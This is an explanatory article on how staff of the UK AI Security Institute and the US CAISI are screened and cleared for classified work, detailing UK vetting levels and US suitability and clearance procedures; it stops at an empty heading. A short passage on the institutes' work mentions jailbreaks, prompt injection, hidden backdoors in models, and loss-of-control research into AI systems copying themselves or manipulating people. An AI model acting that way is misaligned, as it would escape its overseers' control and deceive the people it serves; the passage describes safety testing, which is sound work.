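# Security clearance requirements for technical staff of government AI safety institutes

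## The institutes, their work and the meaning of a clearance

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose scientists and engineers study frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, and test them for dangerous abilities. Developers often let an institute try a model before releasing it to the public. The tests cover subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and some draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge, so governments screen the people who run them. The screening may be only a check of identity and criminal record, but some jobs require a security clearance, which is a government's formal decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level.

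The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both date from November 2023. They do similar work but differ a good deal in size and in their place in government.

### The British institute

The British government launched AISI, first called the AI Safety Institute, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to AISI's *Careers*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems or commit fraud.

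Until the summer of 2026 AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham's new government then broke up. The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Two days later the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* said AISI would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two descriptions overlap because the new office takes in the Cabinet Office's core functions. Job notices from before July 2026 name DSIT as the employer. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko, who warned that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models.

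AISI is large for a body of its type. In mid-2026, AISI's *About* listed funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, with backgrounds in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Some policy and operations staff came from the national security community, and the then interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

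### The American centre

The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The centre was given a third name in the autumn of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name, which now heads the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The dates suggest that the order prompted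 the change. NIST's website still carries both CAISI and CAISSI, and most documents about the centre's work and recruitment use CAISI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's. That ratio implies a British budget of around $80 million, roughly in line with the £66 million that AISI reports. The story also reports that a new CAISI director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of models but still issues draft guidance.

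CAISI is part of NIST, but its position in government is not fully settled. In October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, then reported that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political pressure on the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, which could make its position more secure.

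### What the technical staff do

Most of the technical work is evaluation. An evaluator picks an ability that could cause harm, writes tasks that require it, runs the model on them and scores the results. Interpreting the scores is often the hard part, since a high score on a written test does not show that a person using the model could carry out the dangerous task in practice. Some evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

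Both institutes work on cyber risks. CAISI's evaluators examine whether models can find weaknesses in software, write code that exploits them and automate the steps of an attack, according to NIST's December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. CAISI also tests what models can do in chemistry and biology, including designing biological molecules, so the page invites applications from biosecurity experts and structural biologists as well as software engineers.

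One example of such work is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from October 2026 that the company Scale AI developed under a research agreement with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The questions concern dual-use chemistry, meaning procedures that could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically right about half the time. The best model scored roughly 67 percent. The models also answered most of the questions that they had flagged as potentially dual-use.

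That last result concerns safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers at both institutes attack safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email.

AISI also studies loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Its researchers study whether models can carry out AI research on their own, copy themselves to other machines or manipulate people, and how an operator might contain a system that does not behave as intended. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial answer in the House of Lords, listed autonomous systems among the institute's main subjects, alongside cyber risks, chemical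 and biological risks and criminal misuse. In November 2026, AISI judged that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). NIST's list of CAISI's duties does not mention loss of control by name. Under that list, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks" and to assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and malign influence, a task that AISI does not advertise.

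Much of this work involves no state secrets. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and NIST describes the national security evaluations that CAISI leads as "unclassified". But CAISI also develops tests with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and AISI's researchers work with national security experts. A chemist assessing whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work may find that the best information is classified.

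### Classified information and clearances

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. The American levels come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Intelligence that would reveal how an agency obtained it may also be controlled as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is an extra restriction rather than a fourth level above Top Secret. A person needs specific approval for it on top of a clearance.

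Britain also has three levels, but they do not correspond to the American ones. The lowest, OFFICIAL, covers nearly all routine government business, which staff can handle without a formal clearance. SECRET is for material that needs protection from highly capable attackers, such as hostile intelligence services. TOP SECRET is for the most sensitive material, whose exposure could cause many deaths or threaten the country's security.

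A person's clearance sets the highest classification of information they may read. Someone cleared for SECRET material may not read a TOP SECRET report, even if it would be useful. Britain and the United States each have their own checks for each level. In both countries, people also use "clearance" loosely for three other things.

In a background investigation, investigators collect facts about a person from records, questionnaires, former employers and sometimes interviews. An official then reads the resulting file and makes a decision, which may have nothing to do with secrets. US agencies also investigate people for ordinary federal jobs, so an employee who has been investigated does not necessarily hold a clearance.

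Nationality rules are also separate from clearance. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor their visas, while applicants for its other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. According to its careers page, vetting varies by role and does not apply to every job. A foreign engineer can therefore work at AISI without a clearance, and British citizens do not hold one automatically.

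The third is a decision that someone is suitable for public employment, meaning that their character and past conduct are compatible with a government job. Fraud or a false statement on the application form can count against a candidate even if the job involves no classified material. Suitability does not guarantee a clearance either, because the clearance decision also weighs the pressure others could put on a person. An honest and competent researcher with close relatives in a foreign government may make a good civil servant and still be refused access to secrets.

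Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see only the classified information their work requires, even if their clearance covers more. Suppose an institute tests whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent. A chemist marks the model's answers against classified notes on the steps where real attempts fail. An engineer with the same clearance keeps the test software running. The engineer does not need the notes for that job, so they may see the model's score but not the notes.

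Test questions can be confidential without being classified. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private because models learn from widely available tests, after which their scores mean little. An evaluator may need permission to see such questions, but does not need a security clearance.

### Four gates

Between a technical specialist and a particular model or document there can be as many as four gates, each with its own decision-maker.

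1. Permission to be employed. The institute must be able to hire the person under the rules on nationality, immigration and residence, and the person must pass the checks that apply to public employees in general.
2. Clearance. If the work involves classified information, the government must decide that it can trust the person with material at that level.
3. Need to know. Whoever controls a particular piece of classified information must accept that the person's task requires it.
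4. The developer's consent. A company that has not yet released a model decides whether an institute may test it, and in what form. It may offer the version that it plans to sell, or a reduced-safeguard model, from which it has removed some or all of the refusal training or filters so that testers can measure the abilities underneath. In the United States, NIST describes this cooperation as voluntary.

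Few tasks involve all four gates. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its public release. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so the testers did not need Z.ai's consent. An engineer who tests an unreleased American model on unclassified programming tasks does need the developer's consent, but the task itself requires no clearance. An intelligence analyst may pass the first three gates and read Top Secret reports on foreign AI programmes every day, but never use an unreleased model.

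## UK national security vetting, level by level

Everyone who joins AISI as a civil servant goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a check that the British government makes on all its staff. Some jobs also require a national security clearance, and the level specified in AISI's notices varies by role. The three main clearances are the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV), each involving a deeper investigation of the applicant's life than the one before. The table draws on the UK Government's *National security vetting*, the official guide to the levels.

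| Clearance | Main purpose | Interview | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | Work close to people, places or information that terrorists might target | Only if concerns arise | Within 10 years, or 5 for some contractors |
| SC | Regular access to SECRET material | Only in exceptional cases | Within 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Always | Within 7 years |

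A department can review a clearance early if it sees a risk. Review periods are shorter for contractors whose company has no Facility Security Clearance, the approval that lets a firm keep classified material on its premises.

### The baseline check

The employer carries out BPSS checks itself. The applicant provides identity documents, proof of the right to work in Britain and details of their jobs over the past three years. They must also account for time abroad totalling six months or more in that period. The criminal record check covers only unspent convictions, which a person must still disclose to an ordinary employer. Someone who has recently come to Britain may have to obtain a police certificate from another country, according to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018).

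A person who passes can work with OFFICIAL information and, in exceptional cases, may see SECRET material under supervision and with written permission from the security team. A researcher who has passed but holds no clearance therefore could not do a job that depended on SECRET documents.

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is a test of suitability for employment, not a clearance. The UK Government's (2024) policy on the standard requires employers to finish the identity and right-to-work checks before starting a vetting application. The checks on criminal record and past jobs can come later.

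### The Counter-Terrorist Check

CTC comes below SC in the list of clearances. People need it if they work close to public figures at particular risk of terrorist attack, enter certain vulnerable sites without an escort, or handle information that would be valuable to terrorists. Under Cabinet Office policy, it is not meant to control access to sensitive information in general. A software engineer might need it only because of the building they work in.

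The applicant fills in a security questionnaire about themselves, their partner, their family and some other associates. Officials compare the answers with the employer's own files, which may include staff reports and sick leave records. They search criminal records again, this time including spent convictions, older ones that a person can usually keep from an employer. They also search the records of the Security Service (MI5), Britain's domestic intelligence agency. An interview follows only if a concern remains or MI5 recommends one.

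The UK added a clearance called Level 1B in October 2022 as part of a vetting reform. The official guide gives it the same purposes, checks and review periods as CTC.

### The Security Check

SC is the ordinary clearance for SECRET work, and in 2018 it was the most widely held of the three. It allows long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material.

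The applicant completes the security questionnaire, and officials make all the CTC checks. They also search the applicant's credit history, because someone in serious debt may be easier to bribe. If that search leaves a question open, the applicant may have to fill in a separate financial questionnaire. Officials can also consult other countries' criminal and security records if they think it necessary. Most applicants have no interview, and those who do usually discuss one particular part of their lives.

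Some people need SC even though they do not regularly read SECRET documents. The guide includes anyone who could, directly or indirectly, do as much damage as someone who does, and anyone who could piece together a full picture of a SECRET project. For example, the administrator of an institute's computers that store SECRET test results may have no reason to open the files, but could copy or delete them. A department can also ask for SC because a person could not make reasonable career progress without it, or because the job involves classified material from another country.

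The Enhanced Security Check (eSC) is the level between SC and DV, and departments use it only for agreed roles. Some of these roles involve SECRET codeword material, which only people admitted to a restricted group may see. Others involve certain information systems or overseas posts with a high risk of espionage. Applicants answer extra questions about their finances and internet use, and all have a detailed interview.

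### Developed Vetting

A person needs DV for frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material or for any access to TOP SECRET codeword material. As with SC, people who could cause equivalent damage from another position also need it.

DV includes the same searches of police, MI5, credit and employment records, then examines the applicant much more closely. The UK Government's *DV*, a guidance pack for applicants, lists separate questionnaires on finances and internet use. Investigators examine what the applicant owns, owes, earns and spends, alone and jointly with a spouse or partner. They may ask for three months of bank and credit card statements, and documents on loans, mortgages and savings. A mortgage or student loan does not count against someone who can manage the repayments.

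The interview usually lasts about three hours and takes place by video call, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants. It covers family, friends, health, travel, alcohol and drugs, sexual history, money and beliefs. The interviewer may ask about general political views, but not which party the applicant supports. Investigators also interview referees who know the applicant well, and may contact past supervisors.

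These intrusive questions are mainly meant to find out whether anyone could put pressure on the applicant. An affair that the applicant's spouse knows about gives a blackmailer less leverage than a secret one. UK Security Vetting tells applicants that the things they find embarrassing usually have little or no security significance. But officials can refuse a clearance because an applicant lied, even if the truth would have caused no problem.

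Very few posts require Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV), which adds an interview with the applicant's supervisor and questions on family and travel. Only a few sponsors can request it, by prior agreement.

### Sponsor, investigator and decision-maker

A researcher needs a sponsor to apply for clearance, so they cannot get it independently to improve their chances of a job. The sponsor is usually a human resources officer or security controller at the organisation that wants the person cleared. The sponsor confirms that the role requires clearance and opens the application, and the applicant then receives a link to the questionnaire. The clearance, if granted, belongs to the sponsoring organisation, so a new employer has to request a transfer.

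Under this arrangement, employers would shut out newcomers if they insisted on candidates with an existing clearance. Cabinet Office policy is that they should not do this, except for short-term posts they must fill urgently. The department responsible for a post decides its clearance level and can raise it if the duties change.

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), a central government service set up in 2017, carries out most of the investigations. At the end of an investigation, a vetting officer completes a form rating the level of concern (low, moderate or high) and the outcome (approve the clearance, approve it with measures to manage a risk, or deny it). The UK Government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank copy of the form.

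The body that makes the final decision varies. The 2018 policy gave the decision to the department that requires the clearance. Under UKSV's more recent guide for applicants, it may fall to UKSV itself, the department, or a security unit that serves several departments. Catherine Little, then permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, told MPs in April 2026 that some departments, including the Foreign Office, could reject UKSV's recommendation, while others had to accept it (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026).

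Little was giving evidence because the Foreign Office had used that freedom to grant DV to Peter Mandelson, the government's choice as ambassador to Washington, after UKSV recommended refusal. Newswav's *‘Unacceptable’ to overrule Mandelson vetting recommendation* reports that when this came out in April 2026, the minister Darren Jones suspended the power of the Foreign Office and a "small number" of other organisations to overrule UKSV. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarised a letter to the committee, the suspension was later extended to every department and will last until Sir Adrian Fulford completes a review of the vetting system.

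The case probably did not affect AISI much. Little told the committee that she had only ever worked in departments, including the Cabinet Office, that had to accept UKSV's recommendation. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. If the same rule applies to its staff, UKSV in effect decides their cases. The department is still responsible for the risks of the people it appoints, as the minister Dan Jarvis told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Public Appointments*, 2026). Fulford's review could again change how power is divided between UKSV and departments. Jarvis has promised to publish a summary of its findings and recommendations.

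### Why residency matters

Vetting depends on records that British officials can access. If someone moved to Britain last year, a search of British police, credit and MI5 records will probably find nothing. That is weak evidence of good character, because the person has had little time to appear in those records. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the person has lived in Britain for ten years.

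Under Cabinet Office policy, applicants are expected to have lived in Britain for a "sufficient period", which may range from three to ten years depending on the level. The policy does not specify how many years each of CTC, SC and DV requires, and the current guide to the levels sets no minimum for any of them. A lack of residency is "not necessarily a bar" under the policy. Officials have to consider which checks they can make and whether the results give them enough confidence.

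The residence periods are norms, though an employer can make them seem like rules. The Welsh Youth Parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) tells applicants that they will be asked whether they have lived in Britain for at least three years. It then repeats that a shorter stay does not necessarily prevent clearance, but a candidate who saw only the question might reasonably give up.

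### How long vetting takes

UKSV does not give applicants a completion date, because each case differs and some checks depend on other agencies. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found a pattern of missed targets and warned that delays could hold up government work, including work on national security. UKSV had begun a plan to stabilise its performance in 2022, so those findings are a poor guide to current waiting times. Applicants cause some of the delay. UKSV's undated *Security Clearance Applicant eBook* reports that 80 percent of applications contain missing or incorrect data, and that 56 percent of cases involve unsuitable referees or wrong contact details. A department may appoint someone conditionally before vetting is complete if it judges the risk acceptable, but UKSV advises applicants not to leave their current job until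 they have the clearance and a start date.

### Keeping a clearance

A clearance can come with conditions. Officials may restrict what the holder does, for example to avoid a conflict of interest, or schedule an interim review of a particular risk after about 18 months to two years. The UK Government's *SC*, the pack for applicants at SC level, lists both outcomes alongside clearance without conditions, so an applicant with a complicated history may be cleared with conditions rather than refused.

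Vetting assesses a person at one moment, so the government uses "aftercare" to keep its information up to date. Anyone with CTC or above must report a new partner, a divorce, a change of name or nationality, or an arrest. SC and DV holders must also report a large change in their finances, such as a bankruptcy or a big inheritance, and DV holders must report a new lodger or housemate. People with eSC, DV or eDV complete a security appraisal with their manager every year. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, UK Security Vetting's guide for existing clearance holders, sets out these duties. It also tells holders not to disclose their clearance level online, so a researcher's public profile should not mention it.

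The department can suspend a clearance or let it lapse if someone repeatedly fails to complete the annual appraisal. It can withdraw a clearance at any time if it loses confidence in the holder. A person who moves from a DV post to one that needs only SC may be able to keep SC clearance, because DV includes all the SC checks, but the new sponsor has to request it.

### Refusal and appeal

Officials may refuse or withdraw a clearance on four broad grounds:

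- links to threats such as terrorism or espionage
- vulnerability to pressure or improper influence
- dishonesty
- other signs that the person is unreliable

None of these automatically rules out a clearance. A conviction matters more if it is serious, recent or one of several, and applicants can still be cleared if MI5 holds information about them. Assessors also consider how open the applicant has been and whether they have dealt with the problem.

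An applicant can withdraw at any stage, but cannot then take a post that requires the clearance. If someone who already has SC is refused DV, officials may also review whether they should keep SC.

Existing employees and contractors can appeal, first inside the organisation that made the decision and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which is chaired by a senior judge. They have 28 days after losing the internal appeal to notify the panel. In exceptional cases, the panel may allow a special advocate, a lawyer who can deal with secret evidence that the appellant may not see. The panel can recommend that the department grant or restore the clearance, but cannot order it to do so.

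Job applicants have much weaker protection. The 2018 policy gives them no vetting appeal. UKSV's later guide has a slightly narrower exclusion, which covers applicants who have no job offer. It does not make clear whether a candidate whose offer depends on the clearance can appeal, and an outside researcher would normally be in that position. The employer may not give a reason for the refusal.

Applicants still have two legal routes, a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal or a judicial review in the High Court. The High Court can examine whether the process was sound and the decision reasonable. If it finds a fault, it can cancel the refusal and send the case back, but it cannot grant the clearance itself.

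## US federal screening, from suitability to top secret clearance

Nearly all new US federal employees go through a background investigation, but most never need a security clearance. Officials first use the investigation to decide suitability, and they consider access to classified information only for jobs that need it. The US check for an ordinary job can go much deeper than Britain's BPSS.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, sets policy on suitability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets policy on clearances.

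### Rating the job

Vetting starts when an official at the hiring agency uses the job description to rate the position for risk and sensitivity, ideally before anyone has applied. Risk is the damage that misconduct could do to the agency's work or to public trust, and it can be low, moderate or high. Sensitivity is the damage the jobholder could do to national security, and its four levels are non-sensitive, noncritical-sensitive, critical-sensitive and special-sensitive.

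The two ratings determine which investigation the new employee undergoes and which form they fill in. The table follows OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026), which took effect on 2 September, and gives two names for each investigation because the government is replacing five numbered tiers with three.

| Designation of the job | Investigation (old name) | Form | Highest clearance it can support |
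|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | Low Tier (Tier 1) | SF 85 | None |
| Non-sensitive, moderate risk | Moderate Tier (Tier 2) | SF 85P | None |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | Moderate Tier (Tier 3) | SF 86 | Secret |
| Non-sensitive, high risk | High Tier (Tier 4) | SF 85P | None |
| Noncritical-sensitive, high risk | High Tier (Tier 5) | SF 86 | Secret |
| Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive, high risk | High Tier (Tier 5) | SF 86 | Top Secret, with SCI if needed |

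The tier alone does not show whether someone has a clearance. Under the new standards, an employee who controls large sums of public money may go through the same High Tier investigation as a colleague who will do Top Secret work, yet receive no access to classified information.

ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) define a sensitive position by the harm its holder could do, whether or not they have access to classified information. An agency might reasonably apply the label to the job of an engineer who runs the servers that hold unreleased models. That engineer would then fill in the SF 86 and face the same standards as someone seeking a clearance.

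An agency that rates a job too high pays for an unnecessary investigation and makes the new employee wait longer. If it rates the job too low, it may give someone access that their checks do not justify.

### From application to first day

If NIST wants to hire a software engineer to test models at CAISI, it can ask about citizenship, military service and past jobs from the start. With some exceptions, it must make a conditional offer before asking about the applicant's criminal record or credit history. The federal suitability regulation, *Suitability and Fitness* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), sets these limits.

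Once the engineer accepts the offer, NIST checks government databases for any earlier investigation it can reuse. If there is none, the engineer completes the questionnaire and gives fingerprints. The agency can then run "high-yield checks", automated record searches that may reveal serious problems early. If the results are clean, it can make a preliminary determination and let the engineer start work while the full investigation continues.

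About 80 percent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who run the vetting reform, based that estimate on data from about half of agencies.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out most of the investigations. It sends the hiring agency a report with both favourable and unfavourable information. Temporary jobs of up to 180 days a year are exempt from the full investigation, but the agency must still run the checks it considers appropriate. A visiting specialist on a short appointment might therefore get a lighter check than a permanent colleague.

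### The suitability decision

An official reads the report and considers ten factors:

- misconduct or negligence in a job
- criminal conduct
- deliberate falsehood or fraud in seeking the job
- other dishonest conduct
- unpaid debts or other legal obligations, including tax returns
- excessive drinking that would affect the work or endanger others
- illegal drug use
- acts intended to overthrow the government by force
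- violence
- any legal bar to employment, such as a citizenship rule

Evidence of rehabilitation from alcohol or drug problems counts in the person's favour. Officials can also consider how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time and the nature of the job. If a 35-year-old programmer had been in a bar fight at 19, lying about it on the form would probably harm the application more than the fight itself.

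These criteria apply directly to the competitive service, the part of the civil service that recruits through open competition. In the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules, the equivalent decision is called fitness. For these positions, agencies must use at least the ten factors and may add others relevant to the job.

Only OPM can take action over fraud in an application. It can bar an unsuitable person from competitive federal jobs for up to three years. OPM's *Implementation Guide Final Rule on Suitability and Fitness* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 30 July 2026 also lets OPM take suitability action against established employees for what they did after joining. The employing agency must first refer the case, and the employee can lose their job even years after passing the entry check.

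### What the reform has changed so far

Trusted Workforce 2.0, the vetting reform that began in 2018, is only partly in place, so old and new tiers coexist. In April 2026, the FBI became the first investigating agency approved to use the new three-tier standards, and the rest have until the end of September 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

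The forms are changing even more slowly. A single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ) will replace the SF 85, 85P and 86, with extra parts for more sensitive jobs. After the White House budget office approved the PVQ, Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86* (2024) reported that it takes a new approach to questions on marijuana, mental health and foreign connections. But agencies collected only a little over 300 PVQs between April and June 2026. DCSA was using the new form at first for people updating their details, so a new employee at that time would almost certainly have filled in an old one.

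Software can approve straightforward cases without a manual review, and did so 102,100 times in fiscal 2025, according to Knouff's OPM memorandum, *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026). DCSA is also trying to use AI for very small decisions that a human then reviews, one of its officials told DiMolfetta in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026). The weak point is the central computer system, which the Defense Department has been developing since 2016. In testimony to Congress, *Personnel Vetting* (2026), the government's audit office (GAO) called for leaders to give the system more attention.

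### The clearance decision

If the engineer's job involves classified information, officials must also decide whether to grant a clearance. The main rules are in Executive Order 12968, originally published in the Federal Register as *Access to Classified Information* (1995). Before seeing anything classified, an employee must have a need to know, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a favourable decision based on an investigation.

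Under the order, agencies must keep the number of cleared people to a minimum. They may not seek a clearance just to ease someone's movement around a building if they can reasonably prevent that person from seeing classified material. In Britain, by contrast, an engineer may need CTC simply because of where they work.

Officials judge applicants under 13 national guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Officials weigh favourable and unfavourable facts together, under what ODNI calls the whole-person concept. But they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and one serious problem can be enough for a refusal. They can also approve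 someone with a warning, or grant an exception and take steps to manage a specific risk.

**Foreign influence** is likely to come up often in AI research, where many people have relatives, former classmates or co-authors abroad. Officials assess whether a foreign contact creates a "heightened risk" that someone could manipulate or pressure the applicant, or an allegiance that conflicts with the duty to protect secrets. The contact alone does not disqualify anyone. Officials consider which country is involved and what the contact does there. A sister who teaches in Canada would normally be less of a concern than a father who works in a Chinese military laboratory. Shares in a foreign start-up or a housemate of any nationality can also raise the issue. Officials may count deep and long-standing ties to the United States in the applicant's favour. Failing to disclose a foreign association when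 required is a separate concern.

**Foreign preference** concerns the applicant's own choices that suggest they put another country first. Dual citizens can hold clearances. Since June 2017, clearance holders throughout the government have been allowed to keep foreign passports and, within limits, use them, according to *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers.

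**Drug use** can block an applicant at either decision. The Bond Amendment, a federal law, prevents agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses controlled drugs illegally, and ODNI applies the same restriction to sensitive jobs that involve no classified information. Agencies have more discretion over past use, and consider how often it happened, how long ago and whether it is likely to happen again. They apply federal drug law, so a researcher who used marijuana legally under California law may still have to explain it.

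**Finances** matter, as in British vetting, because of the risk of bribery. ClearanceJobs reports that the questionnaire asks whether the applicant has been more than 120 days late on any debt in the past five years. Unexplained wealth can be as worrying as debt, so a researcher who became rich by selling shares in an AI company should be able to document where the money came from. Clearance holders must also consent to government access to their bank, credit and foreign travel records while they have access to secrets and for three years afterwards. Investigators may use that consent only on specified grounds, such as heavy debt or credible evidence of a leak.

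### Interim clearances and SCI

Executive Order 12968 lets an agency with urgent work grant temporary eligibility, usually called an interim clearance, before the investigation ends, but only in exceptional circumstances. The agency must justify the decision in writing, speed up the investigation and limit the person's access to the kinds of classified information the task requires. If the final decision is unfavorable, access ends immediately.

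The preliminary determination that lets most new employees start work does not give them access to classified information, unlike an interim clearance. An engineer with only the preliminary determination could test a model on unclassified tasks from the first week but could not work on the classified part of the same project.

Agencies can also clear someone for a single classified project, provided that person has passed the normal investigation. The agency must limit the person's access to that project and set in advance a date or event that ends it. This could suit an institute that needs a specialist for one classified test, though it would save little time if the specialist had never been investigated.

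SCI eligibility requires a separate decision from a Top Secret clearance, but the same 13 guidelines apply to both. The High Tier investigation can support either one, as well as Q access, the Energy Department's authorisation for nuclear secrets. Officials divide SCI into separate compartments, so two colleagues with TS/SCI may be unable to discuss each other's projects. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. Under ODNI's guidelines, the examiner's reading of the charts cannot justify a refusal unless other significant information supports it.

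### Why clearances go to citizens

The U.S. Code's *Access to Classified Information*, enacted in 1994, requires the president to set procedures for such access. It also requires a background investigation before any executive branch employee gets access, unless the president permits otherwise. The rule limiting ordinary eligibility to US citizens comes from Executive Order 12968, so a later president could relax it with a new order.

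The order also lets an agency grant access to an immigrant or foreign national with special expertise, but only for compelling reasons. This is commonly known as a limited access authorization. It covers a specific programme, project or contract, and cannot exceed the level of information that the United States has decided may be released to the person's country of citizenship. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. Only the head of the agency or a designated senior official can make exceptions to these requirements.

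For example, a British chemist and a Russian chemist might have the same rare knowledge of nerve agents. The US shares a great deal of intelligence with the UK, so an agency might be able to show the British chemist the classified notes for one test. It probably could not release anything comparable to the Russian chemist, however trustworthy they were. The authorization would not let either chemist browse other classified work, or exempt them from any citizenship rule on employment.

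### Moving jobs and staying cleared

In principle, agencies must accept one another's investigations and clearance decisions. An engineer who moves from the Defense Department to CAISI should not have to start again unless the new job needs a deeper investigation or new information casts doubt on the old decision. Knouff asks agencies to complete qualifying transfers within three days. The official average is two days, but it covers only moves within the Defense Department. Moves between departments may take longer because government databases cannot always record a suitability decision and a clearance for the same person.

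An engineer who transfers keeps their eligibility for access to classified information, but does not automatically keep access to the former employer's files. If the new job involves no classified work, the order requires access to end.

Cleared employees used to undergo a new investigation every few years. Continuous vetting, which checks records automatically throughout a person's employment, has replaced almost all of these investigations, and DCSA retired its old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. An arrest can now raise an alert soon after it happens rather than coming to light at the next review. The number of alert cases awaiting investigation tripled to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

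People in ordinary federal jobs also come under continuous vetting. Agencies were supposed to enrol everyone in non-sensitive public trust positions (those rated moderate or high risk) by September 2025, but had enrolled only 54 percent by June 2026. Even with these automated checks, ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* requires people with clearances or sensitive jobs to report certain activities, including private foreign travel, in advance if possible. DCSA (2026) also requires cleared contractors to submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

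### How long it takes

Between April and June 2026, the investigation alone took an average of 82 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, and 57 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The whole process, from the agency's first request for information to the recorded decision, averaged 148 and 85 days in the previous quarter for the fastest 90 percent of cases. The council projected 146 and 82 days for April to June, about twice its targets of 75 and 40. For October to December 2025, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, but those figures cover the fastest 90 percent of industry cases, meaning contractors at private companies, not NIST staff. The government-wide averages for that quarter were 205 and 92 days, according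 to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). All these numbers are approximate, since GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data.

### Challenging a refusal

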